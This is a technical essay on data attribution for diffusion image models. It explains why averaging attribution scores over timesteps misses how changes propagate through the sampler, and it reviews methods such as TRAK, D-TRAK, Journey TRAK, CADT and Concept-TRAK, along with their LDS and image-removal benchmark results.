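Take a deterministic sampler and number its inference steps backwards, so that the last one is step 1. Step $k$ computes $x_{k-1}=F_k(x_k,\theta)$. Let $S_k$ be the derivative of its output with respect to the noisy image it receives, and $Q_k$ the derivative with respect to the parameters. If removing photograph $i$ changes the parameters by $\Delta_i$, the output of the last step changes by

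$$\Delta x_0\approx Q_1\Delta_i+S_1\,\Delta x_1 .$$

The first term is the direct effect of the new parameters on the last step, and the second is the change that arrives from the step before. Applying the same rule to $\Delta x_1$, then to $\Delta x_2$, and so on back to the starting noise, which doesn't change, gives

$$\Delta x_0\approx\sum_{k=1}^{T'} S_1S_2\cdots S_{k-1}\,Q_k\,\Delta_i .$$

The direct effect at each step is multiplied by the sensitivities of all the steps that follow it. An average with equal weights omits these products, which amounts to assuming that a change matters equally at whichever step it occurs.

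Here is an example with two inference steps and a picture consisting of one number. The second step passes on only 0.1 of any change in its input. For simplicity, a training image's score at each step is the shift it causes in that step's output.

| Training image | Shift at the first step | Shift at the second step | Averaged score | Effect on the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
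| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 0 |

A and B have the same averaged score, but B changes the picture ten times as much. C has by far the highest score but no effect, because its two shifts cancel before the picture is finished. Briq and colleagues likewise point out that a large local change in their models need not produce a large change in the output.

Later steps can also magnify a change. Suppose the picture is a single pixel whose value is usually near −3 (dark) or 3 (bright), with a standard deviation of 1 around each peak. A perfect deterministic sampler with very small steps preserves the order of pixel values, so it multiplies a small change in the starting noise by the density of the starting noise divided by the density of the finished pixel. This factor is about 1.6 for a pixel that ends at 3, and 90 for one that starts at 0, halfway between dark and bright.

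Something similar presumably happens during the short interval in which a feature such as the horse forms. A training photograph that slightly shifts the noisy image while a horse and a deer are both still possible could determine which animal appears, but the same shift later might change only a few hairs.

Choosing better weights for the timesteps would not fully solve the problem. The sensitivities differ for every picture, and they are matrices, so one step can magnify a change in the animal's outline and shrink a change in the colour of the grass, which a single weight $w_t$ cannot do. Researchers who weight steps unequally also don't agree on which ones to favour. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* gives more influence to low noise levels because their attribution signal is stronger, while MUCS leaves out the last 30% of the sampler's steps, and neither choice is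 based on measuring how changes pass through the sampler.

### Computing the effect on the picture

An exact score also needs to measure a feature $h(x_0)$ that can go up or down, such as a classifier's confidence that the picture shows a horse. The squared distance between the new picture and the old one would give every training image a score of zero, because at the original parameters the distance is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too.

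For such a feature, the calculation starts at the finished picture and moves back through the sampler. Let $v_0$ be the gradient of $h$ with respect to the pixels, and compute

$$v_k=S_k^\top v_{k-1},\qquad \nabla_\theta h=\sum_{k=1}^{T'}Q_k^\top v_{k-1}.$$

The vector $v_k$ measures how strongly the feature responds to each pixel of the noisy image $x_k$. The resulting gradient can replace the usual query gradient in the TRAK formula without changing the stored training gradients. Like the loss and D-TRAK gradients, it is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian of the predicted noise, but its weights are the effects on the feature.

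For 50 inference steps, the calculation takes 50 backward passes, about as many as averaged Journey TRAK. It needs more memory if the program keeps the intermediate results of every step. *AdjointDPM* (2023) describes a way to pass gradients back through a whole diffusion sampler, so computing the derivative is feasible. The harder problem is probably that the formula is a linear approximation across 50 consecutive steps. It may work when the horse in an image becomes slightly browner and fail when the horse becomes a deer. The estimate of $\Delta_i$ also remains as uncertain as before.

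Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, avoid estimating a change in parameters. They start from the formula for the ideal denoiser, which depends directly on the training data, and work out how it changes when some images get slightly more weight. They then follow the change along the sampling trajectory. With $z_s$ for the noisy image at time $s$, $u_s$ for the direction in which the sampler moves it, and $\eta$ for the extra weight, the displacement $\psi_s$ of the image obeys

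$$\frac{d\psi_s}{ds}=\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial\eta}(z_s)+\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial z}(z_s)\,\psi_s .$$

This is the chain rule again, with infinitely many small steps. The first term is the new change at time $s$, and the second carries the earlier changes forward. The result is a predicted change for every pixel, whereas most attribution methods predict a single number such as the loss. The equation also holds for samplers that add random noise, as long as the noise stays the same.

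To test the method, Scarvelis and Solomon trained one model on CelebA and another on a mixture that gave 10% weight to photographs matching "a photo of an old man". They then compared the predicted and actual changes in pictures generated from the same noise. They did the same for a model of handwritten digits, with printed digits as the added images. The table gives the median correlations between predicted and actual changes for the method and for a baseline, which matches each generated picture to images from the new data and predicts that the picture will move toward them.

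| Change to the model | Faces, sensitivity | Faces, baseline | Digits, sensitivity | Digits, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the mixture | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning on the added images | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

These results are encouraging for a method that needs no training gradients. However, they concern whole groups of added images, and adding a group of pictures of old men changes a generated face in a fairly predictable way. Measuring the influence of a single photograph among thousands is harder. The baseline also ignores the sampler. Finding out how much the sensitivities matter would require dropping the second term of the equation and seeing how far the correlations fall.

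Briq and colleagues tried simply adding up local effects with equal weights. For each group of faces, they calculated its share in the ideal denoiser's prediction at every point of the trajectory and integrated that share over time. The group with the highest total was the most influential one for 48.4% of pictures. Comparing the finished picture with the centre of each group, using features from an image network called DINOv2, did slightly better at 51.6%, so following the trajectory with equal weights gave no advantage in this test. The missing sensitivities may be one reason, but the disagreement between random seeds limits every method here.

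### The case for averaging

An average over steps still has a definite meaning. When the query gradient comes from re-noised copies of the finished picture, the averaged score estimates how much a training image changed the model's average denoising error around that picture. If the photograph of the red car on grass lowered the error at noisy timesteps and raised it by as much at clean ones, it left the average error unchanged, and zero is the right score. Georgiev and colleagues are right that this score does not describe the photograph's role in forming the picture, but researchers can still check it by retraining.

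Averaging also produces a single ranking, which is needed in practice. Picking one step instead is a weighting too, with all the weight on that step.

Averaging over steps makes the ranking more reliable only to the extent that the true scores at different steps agree. Averaging 50 independent errors cuts their variance to a fiftieth. If the true scores at the 50 steps are also uncorrelated, averaging cuts their variance by the same factor, and the ranking is no more reliable than one from a single step. If the true scores at any two steps have a correlation of 0.2, their average keeps about 22% of the original variance, compared with 2% for the errors, so the ratio of signal to noise improves about elevenfold. Nearby steps do agree, so averaging should help somewhat even if distant steps don't.

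### Keeping the steps apart

CADT, from *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, is the most developed attempt to avoid averaging over steps. It still gives each training image a single score, but it compares the steps before adding anything up.

For example, to study the shape in a picture of a red triangle, CADT runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the label "red triangle" and once with "red circle". The difference between the internal activations in the two runs is the response to the shape. Anything the runs share, such as the colour, should largely cancel.

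It collects these responses at several timesteps and with several noise draws, and describes them in two ways:

- The strength of each channel (one of the parallel maps of activations in a layer) is the logarithm of the root mean square of its response over all positions in the image.
- The direction is the change in a channel's response from one timestep to the next, scaled to length 1.

Responses that vary a lot between noise draws count for less. The complete description, called a trajectory descriptor, keeps the timesteps in order. CADT divides it into blocks, standardises each block using the training images, and computes

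$$\sum_b w_b\,h_b(q)^\top\big(Z_b^\top Z_b+\lambda I\big)^{-1}h_b(x_i).$$

Here $h_b(q)$ and $h_b(x_i)$ are block $b$ for the generated image and the training image, $w_b$ is a fixed weight, and $Z_b$ stacks the blocks of all training images. The formula has the same form as the TRAK score, with activations in place of gradients. The inverse matrix reduces the influence of patterns that many training images share.

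One test used a model trained on CIFAR-100 images with only two labels, animal and plant. For each of 370 generated pictures, the researchers counted how many of the top five training images shared the picture's finer category.

| Method | Same superclass | Same class |
|---|---|---|
| CADT | 50.6% | 21.7% |
| D-TRAK | 45.3% | 18.5% |
| TRAK | 41.4% | 15.3% |
| DAS | 12.0% | 1.6% |
| Journey TRAK | 10.8% | 2.0% |

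With 59 classes, random lists would match the class about 1.7% of the time. DAS does no better than that here, although it had the highest LDS in every comparison with TRAK and D-TRAK described earlier, so the two tests measure different things.

Precision of this kind measures whether the top training images share an attribute with the generated picture, not whether they caused that attribute. A program that looked up the picture's class and returned random photographs of that class would score 100% without using the model. Its list would probably predict the effects of retraining poorly, because it treats every photograph in a class alike.

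The researchers avoided the LDS because it may find almost no effect if, for example, half of the training images contain circles, since a model trained on a random half of the data will still draw circles. The researchers show mathematically what removing one training image's descriptor from the comparison means, but they say this is different from removing the image and retraining. They also ran some deletion experiments, but most of their evidence is about matching attributes.

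A test with false labels comes somewhat closer to measuring causation. The researchers labelled some animal photographs as plants before training, then checked whether each method traced pictures generated under the plant label back to those photographs. Among the top five, CADT found them 38.3% of the time and D-TRAK 35.7%. Replacing CADT's matrix formula with an ordinary cosine between the same descriptors raised its figure to 52.5%. The descriptors evidently contain useful information, but the covariance correction hurt performance in this test.

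On ArtBench, CADT matched styles almost perfectly, as did several other methods when there were only two styles. Matching objects was much harder. With five styles and pictures of cats or dogs, 14.7% of CADT's top ten training images contained the right animal, compared with 3% for the best alternative, though the comparison used only 30 pictures. The model had learned about cats and dogs before it was fine-tuned on ArtBench, so its animals may not have come from the paintings.

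### Does CADT need separate steps?

CADT differs from the other methods in several ways, so its use of separate timesteps may not be the main reason for its results. In a reduced version of the method, adding the changes between timesteps to the strengths raised superclass precision from 13.7% to 31.6%, but this adds new information about direction as well as time. A direct test would average the same responses over the timesteps before comparing them.

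In an experiment with coloured shapes, timesteps 300 to 100 gave the strongest evidence for both shape and colour. Since the timing didn't separate the two features, the paired labels presumably did.

The researchers also looked for information that a single score loses. They took 12 pairs of butterfly photographs whose scores from Concept-TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, were nearly equal for a generated butterfly. The internal responses to the two photographs in a pair differed more (median distance 0.656) than responses to one photograph with different noise draws (0.451). Photographs with nearly equal scores can therefore have different patterns over time, which is expected because two different photographs will usually produce different activations. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference affected the generated butterfly.

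Concept-TRAK suggests that a method can separate features and still average over timesteps. It scales the gradients, then gives every timestep equal weight. To attribute a feature of one particular picture, it takes noisy images from the sampling trajectory that starts with that picture's original noise. For the training images, it runs the DDIM sampler backwards, from the clean image towards noise, which gives the same noisy image every time. In the experiment with newly learned words, switching to these reversed trajectories raised the share of examples found in the top ten from 0.335 to 0.564, and scaling the gradients then raised it further.

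Concept-TRAK's output function makes it specific to a feature. The function compares the network's prediction for a prompt such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its prediction for "pencil drawing", and the method attributes the difference. When a model trained without any red triangles generated them, 80% of Concept-TRAK's top ten training images had the right shape and 90% had the right colour. All of the top images from D-TRAK and DAS had the right shape, but none had the right colour.

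*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* repeats this experiment with smaller images and gets the opposite result for D-TRAK, which is nearly always right about colour but right about shape only 1% of the time. CADT scores above 90% on both. Both experiments suggest that one ranking for a whole picture can miss a feature completely, though which feature it misses seems to depend on details of the setup. They also suggest that specifying the feature fixes this, whether or not the method then averages over steps.

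## Whether averaged scores predict the effect of removing images

Most of the evidence for averaged scores comes from one LDS benchmark, which Zheng and colleagues set up in 2023. Lin, Tao and colleagues reused it to test DAS, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* followed it in October 2025. The benchmark checks predictions of the diffusion loss on the finished picture. In a few smaller experiments, researchers delete training images and compare the generated pictures directly.

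### What the benchmark measures

For CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues drew 64 random halves of the 5,000 photographs and trained three models on each half. To get a model's true value for a generated picture, they made three noisy copies of it at each of the 1,000 timesteps and averaged the squared error over all 3,000 copies. They then averaged this value over the three models trained on each half, which gave 64 numbers per picture. The LDS measures how well the summed attribution scores predict the order of these numbers.

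A rank correlation over 64 numbers is imprecise. For a single picture, even useless scores would typically give an LDS about 13 points above or below zero. The published figures are averages over 1,000 pictures, but all the pictures share the same 64 halves, so averaging doesn't remove all of the error. The remaining error is about 0.4 to 0.7 points for gradient-based methods on generated CIFAR-2 images.

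The true value is an average over timesteps, so a high LDS shows that a score predicts average loss. In this test, the retrained models only denoise copies of a picture that another model made, and never generate a picture themselves.

In an invented example with two timesteps, model A has a loss of 0.100 at timestep 100 and 0.010 at timestep 600, while model B has losses of 0.104 and 0.007. The benchmark ranks B as the worse fit because its average loss is slightly higher. But B's loss is 30% lower at timestep 600, where the CIFAR-10 horse forms, so B might be more likely to generate the horse. The timesteps at which the retrained models' losses differ most in absolute terms affect the ranking most, whether or not they matter most for the picture.

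Whether the scores predict anything also depends on the output function used as the target. When Zheng and colleagues used the squared size of the predicted noise, which is the quantity D-TRAK differentiates, every method they tested scored close to zero, including D-TRAK with 0.15. They suggest that this quantity may not be close to a sum of separate contributions from the training images. With the variational bound as the target, D-TRAK scored 18.24 and TRAK 11.88. They chose the diffusion loss partly because it gave D-TRAK higher scores, though D-TRAK outperformed TRAK with both the bound and the loss.

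The reported scores for TRAK and D-TRAK also use the damping term $\lambda$ that did best on the benchmark out of many values tried. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires the 192 retrained models, so someone without them might get lower scores.

A method can have a low LDS without relying on bad approximations. Zheng and colleagues estimated each photograph's effect directly by training up to 512 models on random halves of the training set, then subtracting the average loss of the models trained without the photograph from the average loss of those trained with it. This needs no gradients and no assumption about the shape of the loss. Its LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images was only 4.12 with 64 models and 12.97 with 512, compared with 25.67 for D-TRAK with a single model. The direct estimate scored low because the effect of one photograph is small compared with the differences between models.

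### The low scores of averaged Journey TRAK

The averaged form of Journey TRAK computes its query gradient from the sampling trajectory, but the benchmark measures loss on re-noised copies of the final image. The table compares the LDS of this method and TRAK on generated images, first with 10 attribution timesteps and then with 100.

| Dataset | Journey TRAK, averaged | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 7.73 → 12.21 | 5.78 → 15.87 |
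| CIFAR-10 | 3.71 → 7.26 | 2.20 → 10.33 |
| CelebA | 6.53 → 10.87 | 7.02 → 14.71 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5.96 → 11.41 | 7.78 → 20.02 |
| ArtBench-5 | 7.59 → 13.31 | 8.79 → 19.54 |

Zheng and colleagues expected the low scores. They say the method was designed to attribute the noisy images along the trajectory, whereas they use it to attribute the finished image.

With 10 timesteps, however, Journey TRAK beat TRAK on both CIFAR datasets, which that explanation alone can't account for. This is probably because Journey TRAK's query gradient always covers 50 inference steps. Going from 10 to 100 timesteps multiplied Journey TRAK's score by 1.6 to 2.0, presumably through better training gradients alone. TRAK's score grew by a factor of 2.1 to 4.7, because its query gradient improved as well. So with 10 timesteps, the precision of Journey TRAK's query gradient can outweigh its being the gradient of the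 wrong function, but with 100 the mismatch matters more.

D-TRAK also takes its query gradient from a function other than the benchmark's target, yet it scores far above TRAK. A mismatch therefore doesn't have to lower the LDS, and its effect depends on which function a method uses in place of the target.

The ArtBench results are another rough check because the sampler used guidance there, which should move the trajectory further from the re-noised images and make the mismatch worse. With 100 timesteps, Journey TRAK reached 57% of TRAK's score on ArtBench-2, compared with 70% to 77% on the CIFAR datasets and CelebA. But it reached 68% on ArtBench-5, close to its result on CIFAR-10.

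A direct test would keep the retrained models but change the target from each model's loss on the re-noised copies to its average loss when denoising the images on the original trajectory. If the explanation is right, Journey TRAK should then outperform TRAK. This test requires no new training, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it. When Georgiev and colleagues tested individual steps, they did match the target to the step, and their scores were useful predictors along the whole trajectory. The results in the table therefore show that averaged Journey TRAK is worse at predicting the loss around the finished picture, but not whether it's also worse at finding the photographs that shaped the picture.

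### Why the same seed gives nearly the same picture

Removal tests compare images from two separately trained models, so they only make sense if models trained on the same data would generate the same image. Georgiev and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. Many independently trained models produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same random seed, and the pixel distance between two models' images was far smaller with matching seeds than with different ones. They call this seed consistency.

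Two well-trained networks can compute nearly the same function even though they start from different random parameters and end with different ones. The training loss is lowest when the network's output for each noisy image is the average of all the noise lists that could have produced it, and that average depends only on the training data. Using the same seed gives both networks the same starting noise and the same noise at any later step where the sampler adds it, so they process nearly the same sequence of images.

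If the value of a one-pixel picture follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a perfect deterministic sampler with very small steps turns the starting noise $z$ into $\mu+sz$. Suppose one model has learned a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and another has learned 0.51 and 0.21. They produce 0.70 and 0.72 from $z=1$, and both produce 0.30 from $z=-1$. Changing the seed, which sets $z$, therefore changes the pixel by at least 0.40 in this example, while changing the model changes it by at most 0.02.

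The agreement isn't guaranteed for every picture. If the starting noise lies close to the boundary between noise that produces a horse and noise that produces a deer, a tiny difference between two models could change which animal appears.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that several public versions of Stable Diffusion produce much more similar images when given the same seed than when given different seeds. This is weaker evidence, because version 1.5 was made by continuing to train an earlier version.

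Seed consistency can also make removal tests uninformative. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point to a result by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained models on two sets that shared no images. When the sets were large enough, the models generated nearly identical pictures from the same seed. Deleting one set and training on the other would leave the picture almost unchanged, so a removal test could not show that any group of images in a training set that large was important.

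### Deleting images and generating again

Georgiev and colleagues used seed consistency to test whether a model would "forget" a picture. They generated 60 pictures with a CIFAR-10 model. For each one, they deleted the training images with the highest scores at timestep 300, retrained the model, and generated again from the same seed. They then measured the pixel distance between the old and new pictures. They repeated the test with training images chosen by CLIP similarity and by pixel similarity. They conclude that the images identified by their scores have a significant effect on the whole generation.

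The scores came from a single late timestep, 300, so for a picture of a horse the list should favour photographs that affect the horse's colour and other details. But retraining removes those photographs from every timestep, and a photograph that affects the colour may also have helped to form the horse. The test therefore shows that removing the photographs on a single-step list can change the finished picture, but not that timestep 300 was the best one to use.

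Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with averaged scores. They used 100 timesteps, deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each of 60 pictures, and retrained. Lin, Tao and colleagues later did the same with DAS. The table gives the medians. A larger distance or a lower CLIP similarity means the picture changed more.

| Dataset and measure | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
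| CIFAR-2, pixel distance | 5.90 | 8.97 | 10.58 |
| CIFAR-2, CLIP similarity | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, pixel distance | 11.02 | 15.07 | Not tested |
| CelebA, CLIP similarity | 0.942 | 0.896 | Not tested |
| ArtBench-2, distance between compressed images | 168.37 | 187.61 | 203.76 |
| ArtBench-2, CLIP similarity | 0.840 | 0.769 | 0.71 |

Lin, Tao and colleagues assign the 0.83 to ArtBench-2 and the 0.71 to CIFAR-2, but they probably swapped the labels, because their TRAK and D-TRAK values are in the opposite order from those of Zheng and colleagues. Apart from this and rounding, their figures for the two older methods match the originals, so they presumably copied those figures and ran only DAS themselves. If their starting model or their 60 pictures differed from those of Zheng and colleagues, the comparison with DAS is less exact than it appears in the table.

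If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the three CIFAR-2 distances correspond to typical changes of about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.19 in each value. The methods rank in the same order as on the LDS benchmark. This is some evidence that predicting the average loss and finding the training images that affect a generated picture are related tasks, even though changes in loss predicted changes in individual pictures poorly.

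As a control, Zheng and colleagues deleted 1,000 training images at random. They plot the results without giving the medians, but they write that the CIFAR-2 and CelebA pictures looked little different. In one example, the original picture shows a car. The retrained model still drew a car after either random deletion or deletion of TRAK's top images, but after deletion of D-TRAK's top images, it drew what looked like a mixture of a car and a horse.

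However, deleting random images can occasionally have a large effect. When Lin, Tao and colleagues deleted 1,000 random CIFAR-2 images for their comparison of losses and noise predictions, two of the 60 pictures changed by pixel distances of 15.3 and 14.5, both well above the median for DAS. A large change in one picture is therefore weak evidence that a method found the right images, and a fair test has to compare whole sets of pictures with a control.

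With pixel distance and CLIP similarity, any change also counts as a success, even one caused by deleting photographs that had a negative influence on the picture. These tests therefore don't measure whether a method got the direction of influence right. This suits DAS, because squaring its scores removes their direction.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured the loss on the original picture after retraining, so their removal test does take direction into account. On CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, they deleted the highest-scoring 2% or 10% of the training set. Deleting the images chosen by their K-FAC method consistently had a larger effect than deleting those chosen by the baselines, but influence functions predicted the size of the change poorly. They conclude that the method can help explore a model's behaviour or select training data, but that better methods are needed where the numbers must be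 accurate, as in copyright disputes.

### From a thousand images to one

CIFAR-2 has 5,000 training images, so deleting 1,000 removes a fifth of the data. The same is true of the CelebA and ArtBench-2 subsets. About half of the CIFAR-2 photographs show cars. If all the deleted images show cars, the new model trains on about 1,500 cars and 2,500 horses, and it isn't surprising that a generated car starts to look like a horse. Deleting 1,000 random photographs of cars would be a more demanding control, because it would show whether a method finds anything more specific than the right class.

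The test also ignores the order of the images. Two methods that pick the same 1,000 images get the same result, even if one ranks the most important photograph first and the other ranks it last. That difference would matter a lot to an artist who wants credit for one photograph. Deleting a single photograph would measure its effect directly, but the result would be as noisy as any leave-one-out score.

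Smaller deletions come somewhat closer. In the later tests of TID and MUCS, researchers deleted only the top 2% for each picture, but they pooled the lists for all the pictures before retraining, so they also measured the effect of removing a large group.

The models tested also limit the evidence. The CIFAR networks are small, and the ArtBench experiments retrained only a LoRA addition to Stable Diffusion, so they couldn't measure the influence of the images Stable Diffusion was originally trained on.

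### Averaged scores against single steps

None of these experiments compares an averaged score with the best single step of the same method. The closest comparison is in an appendix by Zheng and colleagues, which tests D-TRAK against the original, step-specific Journey TRAK. They again deleted 1,000 images for each of 60 pictures, but stopped the retrained model at timestep 400 or 300 and compared the partly denoised images. D-TRAK used the same averaged scores at both timesteps. Journey TRAK used separate scores for each timestep, with 10 noise draws, averaged over eight models.

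| Dataset and measure | Timestep | D-TRAK, averaged | Journey TRAK, single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, pixel distance | 400 | 7.39 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-2, pixel distance | 300 | 8.71 | 7.01 |
| CIFAR-2, CLIP similarity | 400 | 0.927 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-2, CLIP similarity | 300 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| ArtBench-2, distance between compressed images | 400 | 194.18 | 174.76 |
| ArtBench-2, distance between compressed images | 300 | 195.72 | 175.06 |
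| ArtBench-2, CLIP similarity | 400 | 0.773 | 0.816 |
| ArtBench-2, CLIP similarity | 300 | 0.740 | 0.805 |

Removing the images selected by the averaged scores caused larger changes in every row, even though the test seems to favour the single-step scores. But D-TRAK also differentiates the size of the predicted noise instead of the loss. That change alone greatly improves the LDS, so it could explain the averaged scores' entire advantage.

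Ordinary TRAK is a better comparison because it uses the diffusion loss, as Journey TRAK does, and here the result is reversed. Zheng and colleagues report that removing images chosen by the single-step scores changed the generated images more than removing those chosen by TRAK's averaged scores. This comparison is also confounded, because Journey TRAK used eight models and TRAK only one. In a related experiment, averaging TRAK over eight models instead of one raised its LDS on ArtBench-2 from 21.32 to 26.50.

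The appendix also suggests that even nearby timesteps can give different results. For one ArtBench-2 picture, retraining without the images listed at timestep 400 produced a man with a white beard, while retraining without those listed at timestep 300 produced a man with a brown beard and a hat. Some of this difference may come from randomness in retraining. The model-swap test of Georgiev and colleagues relies on scores barely changing between those timesteps, which may not hold for every picture if the lists really differ that much.

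TIDE's and Motive's good results with a single noise level don't settle the question, because TIDE's network had already been trained on many noise levels and Motive was used to choose video clips for fine-tuning.

To compare averaged scores with single-step scores cleanly, a researcher would compute TRAK scores at ten timesteps on one model, average them to get an eleventh list, and retrain after deleting the top images from each list in turn. For 60 CIFAR-2 pictures, this takes 660 training runs. With 4,000 images and 200 epochs per run, the total is about 530 million gradients. The 500 CIFAR-10 models in the LDS test of Georgiev and colleagues would have needed roughly five times as many at 200 epochs each. The researcher would have to pick the best single step on one set of pictures and test it on another, since the best of ten noisy results will look good partly by chance.
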